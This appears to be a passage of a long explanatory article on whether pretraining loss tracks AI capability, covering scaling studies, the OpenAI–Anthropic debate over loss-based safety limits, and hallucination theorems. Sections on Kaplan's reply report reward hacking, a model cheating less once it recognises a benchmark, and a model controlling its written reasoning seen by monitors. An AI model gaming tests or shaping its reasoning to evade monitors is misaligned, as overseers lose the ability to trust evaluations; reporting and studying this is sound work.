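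The researchers did not see this decline in the 7-billion-parameter version, which they followed up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B's decline began at roughly 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would need over 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point, but the experiment cannot show whether it does. This matters in practice because the smallest K2-Horizon model was trained on 3,200 tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues also found overtrained models harder to fine-tune, although their overtrained models still outperformed models trained by Chinchilla's rule.

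Weight decay, which subtracts a small fraction of every parameter's value at each update, has a related effect. For the OLMo models in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, that fraction is 0.004% at the peak learning rate with the usual setting of 0.1, and ten times larger with a setting of 1.0. The study covers models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 10 to 210 billion tokens. The clearest reversal is in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, or 140 per parameter.

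| Weight decay | Pretraining loss | Base model's accuracy on five tests | Rank after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | 61% | 3rd |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60% | 1st |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56% | 2nd |

Before fine-tuning, the models with lower loss scored higher. Fine-tuning moved the model with the lowest loss from first place to last. The increase in loss from the top row to the bottom is about as large as the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts from cutting this model's training text to about a quarter.

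The researchers varied only the weight decay, so it must have caused the change, though they are less sure how. A simple classifier identified the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the internal representations of models with high weight decay, which suggests that fine-tuning started from more useful representations. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the same setting gave the lowest loss and the best result after fine-tuning, though they tried only three settings. They caution that for very large models trained for a long time, a lower loss may matter more than easier fine-tuning.

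Loss and later usefulness diverged most widely in a chemistry study. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models with 60,000 to 204 million parameters on 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens. The models learned to fill in hidden symbols in molecules written as text, and were then tested on 36 tasks, such as predicting a molecule's quantum-chemical properties.

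More parameters, data or compute always lowered the loss, but the effect on task scores depended on which of these increased. Larger models mostly did better. For a model of 4.9 million parameters, increasing the data from 0.7 to 2.7 billion tokens usually helped, but increasing it further to 5.3 billion helped little or made results worse. Over four passes through the full data, one such model's scores after fine-tuning soon levelled off, and its scores with a linear probe tended to fall. On 26 of the 36 tasks, a lower loss went with a worse probe score. Performance peaked before the end of the first pass.

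By the end of that pass, the model had trained on about 8,700 tokens per parameter, far more than almost any language model trained on ordinary text. The tasks were also less closely related to the pretraining than most language benchmarks are. Encyclopedias contain the answers to many quiz questions, but a molecule's notation doesn't state its quantum-chemical properties. The study's warning therefore applies more to small, heavily trained models in specialised fields than to general chatbots. The study also weakens the explanation based on flatness. Sagawa and Kojima measured the same kind of curvature as Liu's group, and it kept improving while the task scores levelled off or fell.

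### Large and small differences in loss

These studies disagree partly because their models covered different ranges of loss. Lourie and colleagues found no trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, among models with similar losses. A trend appeared in Gadre's models, which covered a wider range.

Chen and colleagues altered training text to make repetition less harmful, and their results allow a more direct check. They tested eight models of 150 million parameters on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The models had the same design and the same 75 million tokens of source text, altered in different ways, and their losses ranged from 3.79 to 4.00. The table shows in how many of the 28 possible pairs the model with the lower loss also had the higher average score.

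| Difference in loss | Pairs | Lower loss, higher score | Lower loss, lower score | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.05 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Over 0.10 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

When two models' losses differed by less than 0.05, the one with the lower loss was no more likely than chance to be the stronger model. It was always the stronger one when the difference was above 0.10. The pairs overlap, and five of the seven in the last row include the same unaltered baseline model, so this is a small test. Some of the reversals are probably benchmark noise. The model with the highest average score had the fourth-lowest loss, but most of its 2.3-point lead over the baseline came from one test, COPA, where it scored 60% and the baseline 50%.

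Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven models of almost equal ability, each of which solved under 1% of the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition. They established the models' true order with 4,096 attempts per problem. Ranking the models by their loss on worked solutions put 14 of the 21 pairs in the right order. For another set of seven models, tested on very hard academic questions, the same method ordered only 10 of the 21 pairs correctly. The models came from different families, and the loss was measured on solutions rather than pretraining text, but loss on the task itself should have been a better guide than pretraining loss.

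Whether lower loss means higher scores depends on more than the size of the difference in loss. Among the fine-tuned weight-decay models, the order of scores was the reverse of what loss predicted, despite a difference of almost 0.10. Loss is a good guide to average scores when models differ only in size and amount of training text and researchers test them without further training. It becomes unreliable when the models differ in training text or method, when fine-tuning follows, or when the new task has little to do with the pretraining text.

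A developer considering a much larger model with the same recipe can therefore expect lower loss to bring better average scores. But if the losses from two recipes differ by only a few hundredths, it is safer to fine-tune a small model from each and test both on the intended task. No fixed number separates a large difference from a small one, because losses on different texts are not comparable.

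## Gains in ability that leave pretraining loss unchanged

Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, so abilities the model gains later, through reinforcement learning or writing out its reasoning, don't change the loss. These gains have been large since 2024, and they are the main reason OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether loss is a good measure of general ability and whether companies should use it to limit how far they develop their models.

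### How a model improves at a fixed loss

A model asked to multiply 47 by 86 has to do the whole calculation internally if it answers at once. If it can show its work, it can write 47 × 80 = 3,760, then 47 × 6 = 282, then the sum, 4,042. Each step is easy, and the model can use the written results in later steps. If a model gets 10% of such products right when it answers at once, but gets each of the three steps right 95% of the time, writing the steps raises its accuracy to about 86%.

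A loss test requires the model to assign a probability to each next token in a finished document without first writing out intermediate steps. If the document goes directly from "47 × 86 =" to "4,042", a model that can't multiply without those steps will have a high loss on the answer, even if it could have got it right by writing them out.

A base model often omits the steps because much of the text it learned from gives only the answer. Reinforcement learning can change this. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts. Suppose the base model answers immediately 95% of the time and writes out the steps the other 5%, and so gets about 14% of the products right. If training reverses those shares, it will get about 82% right, even though it is no better at arithmetic.

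Reinforcement learning can also train a model to check its work, drop a failing approach or use software tools. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge and post-training as what gives the model access to it. This simplification is useful, but it understates how much a model can learn from a long run of reinforcement learning.

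The effect on benchmark scores has been large. Epoch AI fitted trends to four measures of AI ability from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence of faster progress in three. The best fit used separate lines for models with and without reasoning training. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Companies seem to have received this boost at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, points out that the pace of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, while the pace of Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both doublings. The popular explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is instead that AI coding agents had begun to accelerate its research.

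### Pachocki's case for loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models on the same sample of its own code. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce breakthrough mathematics. As thezvi notes, loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3.

Jakub Pachocki argued in OpenAI's post that loss is the best single measure of progress because pretraining creates the abilities that later training draws out. He describes pretraining as building a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. The losses above correspond to 1.43 bits per token for GPT-3.5 and 1.10 for the mathematics model. Benchmarks become less useful over time, and the ones researchers used for GPT-3 were nearly useless by the time of GPT-4. A developer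 can keep measuring loss as long as it stays above the floor.

He also worries about AI systems improving pretraining itself. The mathematical results arrived suddenly, and he thinks a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. A cap on training compute would miss this progress, because better methods reach the same loss with less compute. Measuring loss would detect it whether people or machines had made the discoveries.

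Pachocki therefore proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, where he also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to become less reliable. He did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

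Pachocki concedes that companies' losses are hard to compare, don't correspond to any particular task, don't reflect progress made after pretraining and have an unknown floor. thezvi's more basic concern is that almost everything about these models improved over time, including loss and mathematical ability. The fact that the mathematical breakthroughs came at a loss of 0.76 therefore doesn't establish how much the lower loss contributed to them.

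### The fast decline of 2026

The steep part of OpenAI's loss curve drew the most attention. At METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend make the later decline four to ten times as fast, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

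The difference between the two rates matters for any limit. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 in about five months at the faster rate and in almost three years at the slower one.

Some of the acceleration may be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the latest rate. Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026, or about 0.04 a year, which is nearly twice the slow rate but only about a quarter of the fast one.

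Pachocki's explanation is close to this. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. Anthropic's loss curve, published in December, also provides some support. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps because it had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. If Anthropic never stalled, it would have had less catching up to do. If the catch-up explanation is right, OpenAI's decline will slow once it has used up its backlog of improvements, so another year at the 2026 rate would be strong evidence against it.

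The measurements also have problems. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The new tokenizer's longer tokens are harder to guess, so without a correction the switch could hide some real progress in the flat stretch. OpenAI also admits that the test sample is small. Because the graph plots loss against dates, it can't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis.

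METR's researchers were also puzzled that no matching acceleration appeared in scores on actual tasks. They looked at their own capability index and at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method places models and benchmarks on a common scale. In its basic form, a model with ability C should score

σ(a × (C − D))

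on a benchmark with difficulty D, where a sets how sharply scores rise with ability and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because a result on any benchmark of known difficulty carries information about C. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Loss and ability have each changed without a matching change in the other. When OpenAI's reasoning models arrived in 2024, the index began rising faster while loss hardly changed. In 2026 loss fell steeply, but the index stayed on its earlier trend. On 5 December METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use a large number of output tokens. Progress at using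 more tokens can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, and the contribution of each skill has varied among OpenAI's models.

This is a hypothesis from a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. It explains the years before 2026 well. To explain 2026, it must also assume that gains from longer reasoning slowed at about the time pretraining sped up, which seems a little convenient. Researchers could test it by scoring the same models with their written reasoning switched off. If the hypothesis is right, those scores should have started rising faster in early 2026.

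### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of what makes them useful.

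The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successors, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. The table shows the figures the site gave for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Trained to reason at length |
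|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, while the loss fell by 0.002. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Epoch AI's public figures show a similar pattern, which helps because a company choosing its own index could choose one that suits its argument. Epoch AI scores GPT-4o at 128.8 and o3 at 146.8, a gap of 18 points. The tokenizer problem doesn't affect the comparison, since all four models use the newer tokenizer.

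GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly equal pretraining losses, probably because OpenAI built all three on much the same base model. This makes the comparison good evidence of how much post-training can add, but it doesn't show whether a better base model would have improved the results further.

Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 comes closer to answering that. OpenAI trained neither to reason at length, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. So between these two models with similar post-training, the one with lower loss was more capable, as Pachocki would expect. Later models suggest how much more capable OpenAI could have made GPT-4.5. thezvi notes that GPT-5.5 has a similar loss, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on Epoch's public index. The Pro version uses a lot of computation on each answer, so not all of the difference comes from training.

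Kaplan's figures show that loss is a poor way to rank finished models, but they are compatible with Pachocki's claim that loss measures the raw material for later training.

### The rise and withdrawal of GPT-4.5

In February 2025, Sam Altman confirmed that GPT-4.5 was the model OpenAI had called Orion, whose reported disappointments had set off talk of a plateau in late 2024. OpenAI released it on 27 February as its largest model so far. According to the published losses, GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, so pretraining had worked, at least in the narrow sense of reducing loss. The improvement was much smaller than the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

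The following scores and prices come from OpenAI's announcements. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, AIME is an American mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. o3-mini was a small, cheap reasoning model.

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| GPQA | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
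| Price per million output tokens | $150 | $10 | $4.40 |

GPT-4.5 answered far more factual questions correctly than either of the other models. It still gave wrong answers to 37.1% of the SimpleQA questions and left almost none unanswered. On problems that need careful reasoning, o3-mini beat it at about 3% of the price. More pretraining had improved GPT-4.5 across the board, but a small reasoning model was a much better choice for a customer with a mathematical problem.

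Altman described GPT-4.5 as the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person, but warned that it was giant, expensive and would not beat the reasoning models on benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, found it slightly better at everything in ways that were hard to point to. He then posted five unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 for the public to judge, and voters preferred GPT-4's answer in four of them. A social media poll is weak evidence, but it suggests that many users would not have noticed the improvement or paid fifteen times as much for it.

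On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after the release, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July. It recommended GPT-4.1, which it said performed similarly or better on many tasks at a much lower price. Subscribers could still use GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT for a while.

A model that sells badly can still be valuable to its developer. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was using Orion in the same way. If so, some of the benefit of the lower loss would show up in the sales of other models. The main commercial objection to GPT-4.5 was its price, and OpenAI later reached a similar loss with GPT-5.5,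 which it sold as a leading model.

Users haven't always liked lower-loss models since then, either. GPT-6.2 Astra has a much lower loss than GPT-5.2, but thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports mostly negative feedback from users, who found that it solved very hard problems but often misjudged what they wanted.

### Whether larger models behave better

Kaplan also thinks that a limit on pretraining could make models less safe. Companies that could not improve their base models would rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to get a high score without doing the task. This is a form of misalignment, which means behaviour that departs from what the developers intended.

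IT之家 lists the automated misalignment scores from Anthropic's recent reports, where lower is better. The scores improve with each step up in model size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But there are only four models, and they also differ in how Anthropic trained them after pretraining. A lower average may also offer little reassurance if a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

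Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in a test environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covers one environment, so the exact figures may not carry over to others, but it shows how a model could earn a good score by recognising the test.

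The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. In a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more frequently in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were still somewhat useful for comparing models. Anthropic's figures are therefore modest evidence that its larger models behave better, but they are too weak to show that lower pretraining loss is the reason.

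### What a limit on loss would restrict

Companies normally want their loss to be as low as possible, but a company near an agreed limit on loss would want to keep its measured loss up. It could easily do so by leaving out training text that resembles the test, or by postponing some of the training until after the official measurement. It might even benefit from a higher loss, as in the experiments with weight decay, where the model with the lowest loss ranked last after fine-tuning. Kaplan invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

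A limit on compute can also miss many new models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a figure of 10²⁶ training operations to decide which models it covers. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, and many with far less. Anthropic told a writer quoted by Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also fell below that figure and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If a company found a way to get a better base model from the same compute, its loss would at least fall, so a limit on loss could take that improvement into account.

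Loss also has the advantage of being available earlier than capability scores. A company can forecast loss before a large run and measure it during the run, but it can measure the finished model's capabilities only after training it and working out how to get the best from it. By then, staff may already be using the model to build the next one.

Kaplan would rather combine capability scores taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also suggests that companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor. Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two positions are closer than the headlines suggested, though they still differ on whether loss should have its own limit.

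Kaplan concedes that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning internally, without putting it into the written text that monitors read. Ability that comes from a lower loss can therefore be harder to monitor. Much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o, by contrast, came from working through problems in writing, where a monitor had some chance of following it. But written reasoning is an imperfect record, since Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes there when told to. Kaplan thinks companies can still catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with an evaluation, if they make their monitoring models stronger as the monitored models grow.

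Limits on loss and on capability scores would therefore guard against different dangers. A lower limit of 0.88 on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, and an upper limit of 145 on Anthropic's index would have done the reverse.

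## Why better prediction of text does not ensure true statements

Neither pretraining loss nor the capability scores that Kaplan prefers directly measure whether a model's statements are true. A model with lower loss can still produce falsehoods because people write false things, which a good predictor reproduces, and because the loss is an average, so a rare fact barely affects it. A good predictor must also give some probability to statements it cannot check, and most of those are false.

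### Imitating what people write

Suppose that nine out of ten web pages containing the words "cracking your knuckles causes" continue with "arthritis". A model gets the lowest loss by giving "arthritis" a probability of 0.9, regardless of what doctors have found. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such answers imitative falsehoods and contrasts them with errors that come from learning the text badly, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643). Lower loss should make the arithmetic errors rarer and the imitative falsehoods more common.

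TruthfulQA tests language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. The researchers tried a first batch on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. Models answered in their own words, and the researchers judged whether each answer was truthful, counting "No comment" as truthful. A separate score recorded whether the answer was informative.

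| | Best model (GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthfulness) | Human with web access |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 58% | 94% |
| Truthful and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

Within most model families, the largest models were the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The first answer is useless but counts as truthful, so some of the small models' advantage came from uninformative answers. That can't fully explain the gap, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version that ruled out vague replies, although no model clearly beat guessing on it.

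Large models might also have answered incorrectly for some reason unrelated to imitation, especially since the researchers had selected many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 model got them wrong. To check this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on the new questions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. Larger models were also less truthful in GPT-Neo/J, a separate family that the researchers had not used to select questions. These checks make imitation the most likely cause of many of the false answers, though all the models were weak by later standards.

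### Trends that reversed in larger models

In 2022, Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. Eleven tasks won. One was to finish a famous saying with an unexpected word, and larger models were more likely to write the usual ending instead. TruthfulQA was designed to expose a similar problem, since in both cases models write familiar text rather than what the user asked for.

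Many of these trends did not hold for larger models. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the eleven tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much compute as those in the contest. Performance still fell with size on only four tasks, while it fell and then recovered on six and rose throughout on one. Wei's group suggested that the tasks where performance recovered contain an easier, misleading task that medium-sized models learn to do and larger ones learn to ignore. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on another of the contest's tasks, which requires a model to judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out.

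A downward trend among small models is therefore no safer to extrapolate than an upward one. Chinchilla's results had already given a reason for caution about TruthfulQA itself. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the model on the multiple-choice version, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 29.5% | 43.7% |
| Chinchilla | 43.6% | 66.7% |

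They concluded that modelling the pretraining text better can by itself greatly improve scores on this benchmark. The result counts against the prediction that lower loss brings more imitative falsehoods. It is compatible with the finding about size, since Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters. Adding the ten examples also raised Chinchilla's score by more than its lead over Gopher without examples. Lin's team had designed the benchmark for use without examples, and suspected that adding them would make models look more truthful than they are in practice.

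Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja later found a serious flaw in the multiple-choice version. Their paper *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) showed that a few simple rules about the answer options could pick the right one 79.6% of the time without using the question. Lin's team responded with a new version that offers one true and one false answer. Chinchilla's score with ten examples is below 79.6%, so it could have come partly from patterns in the answers that the examples made easier to spot. Nobody has shown that it did, and the gain without examples is harder to explain this way.

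TruthfulQA also has smaller problems. An outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample of its reference answers, although Lin's team thought some of these disagreements were the checker's mistakes. The questions and answers have also been online since 2021, so a later model may score well because it was trained on them.

Chinchilla predicts text better than Gopher, but the two models scored about the same on a test of toxicity, meaning insults, threats and similar language. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages from Chinchilla without a prompt and scored them with an automatic classifier. The average toxicity score was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher, and the most toxic 5% of passages started at 0.238 for Chinchilla and 0.230 for Gopher. The researchers considered the difference negligible. We would expect this result if the models imitate their training text, because both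 learned from much the same text, and predicting it better should not lead a model to produce fewer insults than the text contains.

### One fact in an average

Imagine a passage of 1,000 tokens in which a single token settles a rare fact, such as the year a minor treaty was signed. One model gives the right year a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. The penalty on that token falls from 2.303 to 0.105, but the average loss falls by only

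(2.303 − 0.105) / 1,000 ≈ 0.002.

The first model could match the second model's loss by raising the probability of each of the other 999 tokens by about 0.2%, for example from 0.500 to 0.501, and still usually get the treaty wrong. Gopher and Chinchilla differ in loss by about 0.03 under the refitted Chinchilla formula, more than ten times the difference due to the treaty.

The loss also does not depend on how much an error would harm a reader. Suppose a leaflet gives the maximum dose of a drug as 4 grams. A model that splits its probability evenly between "4" and "8" receives a penalty of 0.69 on that token. It receives the same penalty for splitting its probability evenly between "maximum" and "highest" where the leaflet says "maximum", even though either word would be correct.

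Pretraining can still teach a model rare facts, because the penalty of 2.303 is large for a single token and training on that passage pushes the model towards the right year. If one token in a thousand depends on a fact of this kind, a fall of 0.002 in average loss across a huge collection of text could reflect thousands of newly learned facts. But it could equally reflect slightly better prediction of punctuation, and a developer can't tell which from the loss alone.

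### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, can't be worked out from other facts the way a product can be worked out from the rules of multiplication. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a good predictor will invent facts of this kind even if its training text contains no errors.

Kalai and Vempala's proof depends on calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often things really happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when the forecast is 30%. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to whole statements. If a model is calibrated, the statements that it generates with a probability of one in a million each also have an average frequency of one in a million among the statements in real text.

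They combined this with a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the birdwatcher can estimate that the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. In the same way, if 20% of the facts in a training collection appear exactly once, about 20% of the facts in further text of the same kind will be new.

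A calibrated model therefore has to assign a total probability of about 20% to statements that were not in its training text. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and for most subjects the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so almost all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

A model could avoid this by repeating only what it has read, but its loss would be higher. The table compares two models on new text in which 20% of the facts are unfamiliar. The penalty covers only the choice between familiar and unfamiliar facts, and the models are otherwise identical.

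| | Calibrated model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to unfamiliar statements | 20% | 1% |
| False statements when generating | about 20% | about 1% |
| Average penalty per fact | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The calibrated model predicts text much better but makes up twenty times as much. Pretraining favours it because a model that assigns almost no probability to unfamiliar facts incurs a very high loss when a true one appears in the text.

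In its simplest form, the theorem holds with a probability of at least 99% and puts the rate of false statements at

H ≥ S − M − 300 × (T/F) − 7/√n.

H is the share of generated facts that are false, and S is the number of facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by n, the number of training documents. M measures miscalibration, and T/F is the ratio of true statements to false ones. Suppose there are a million documents with one fact each, 200,000 of those facts appear once, and there are 100,000 plausible falsehoods for every truth. For a perfectly calibrated model,

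H ≥ 0.200 − 0 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.190.

At least 19% of the facts the model generates will be false. If training after pretraining raised the miscalibration M to 0.15, the guaranteed minimum would drop to 4%. Kalai and Vempala also described a calibrated model that makes up facts at a rate no higher than S, so no one can prove a much higher minimum without further assumptions.

The theorem also accounts for the behavior of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two and were common in the 1980s and 1990s. They had far higher losses than current models but seldom produced convincing falsehoods, because most of their output was gibberish.

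The theorem does not predict errors about facts that appear many times in training, such as national capitals. It also does not explain the invented book and article references for which chatbots became notorious, since publications are usually mentioned in several places. Kalai and Vempala suspect that these references come from other weaknesses, such as limited capacity to store so many details.

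### Generating answers and checking them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". To do this, they compared producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid.

Their judging test is an even mix of true statements from real text and random plausible errors. Any language model can take it. The model's verdict is "valid" if it gives the statement more probability than 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The share of statements it generates that are false is then at least

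2 × (share it misjudges) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at that one cut-off.

The factor of two arises because true statements make up half the test. Suppose a model fails to recognise 20% of them, and so misjudges 10% of the whole test. If the model is calibrated, 20% of what it generates also falls below the cut-off. Nearly all of this output is false, because there are few true statements and each one below the cut-off has only a tiny probability.

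Kalai and colleagues also showed why pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce its loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment will therefore have made it by the time it reaches a minimum of the loss. In OpenAI's published graphs for GPT-4, the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Those graphs cover choices among four letters, so they are only indirect evidence about whole statements.

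Birthdays are their main example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact minimum depends on N, the number of training examples. There are 364 wrong answers for each person, so the error rate for a calibrated model is at least

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × ln N)/√N.

This figure is 18% with 100 million examples but 8% with one million, so the rule of thumb is accurate only for very large collections of text.

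Other mistakes come from how a model processes text. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The answer follows from the spelling, but the model processes text as tokens such as "SEE" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, spelled the word out and answered correctly. Reasoning can fix this kind of error, but it can't recover a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

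### Assumptions and objections

Some of the assumptions behind these theorems make their conclusions stronger. For example, the theorems assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, but real text contains many, which should raise the error rate. Other assumptions could make the theorems overstate the problem. The simplest version requires every statement the model has not seen to be equally likely to be true, but real facts often follow patterns. If someone eats lunch at the same café every day, a model that learns this habit will make fewer false statements about where they ate. Kalai and Vempala also assumed that each document contains at most one fact, and conceded that documents with several might make models less prone to invention.

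*Innovation* (2026) points out that the original theorem has no independent notion of truth. It counts a statement as a fact if the statement could appear in the kind of text used for training. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if that statement is a correct new theorem. This definition causes few problems for facts nobody can deduce, such as a person's birthday or what someone ate for lunch, but it fits badly when a model reasons its way to something true that no one has written down.

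*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* makes a claim about calibrated models, and Kalai and Vempala warn against reading it as a claim about all chatbots. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never make anything up, but it would predict text very poorly. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, calls it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

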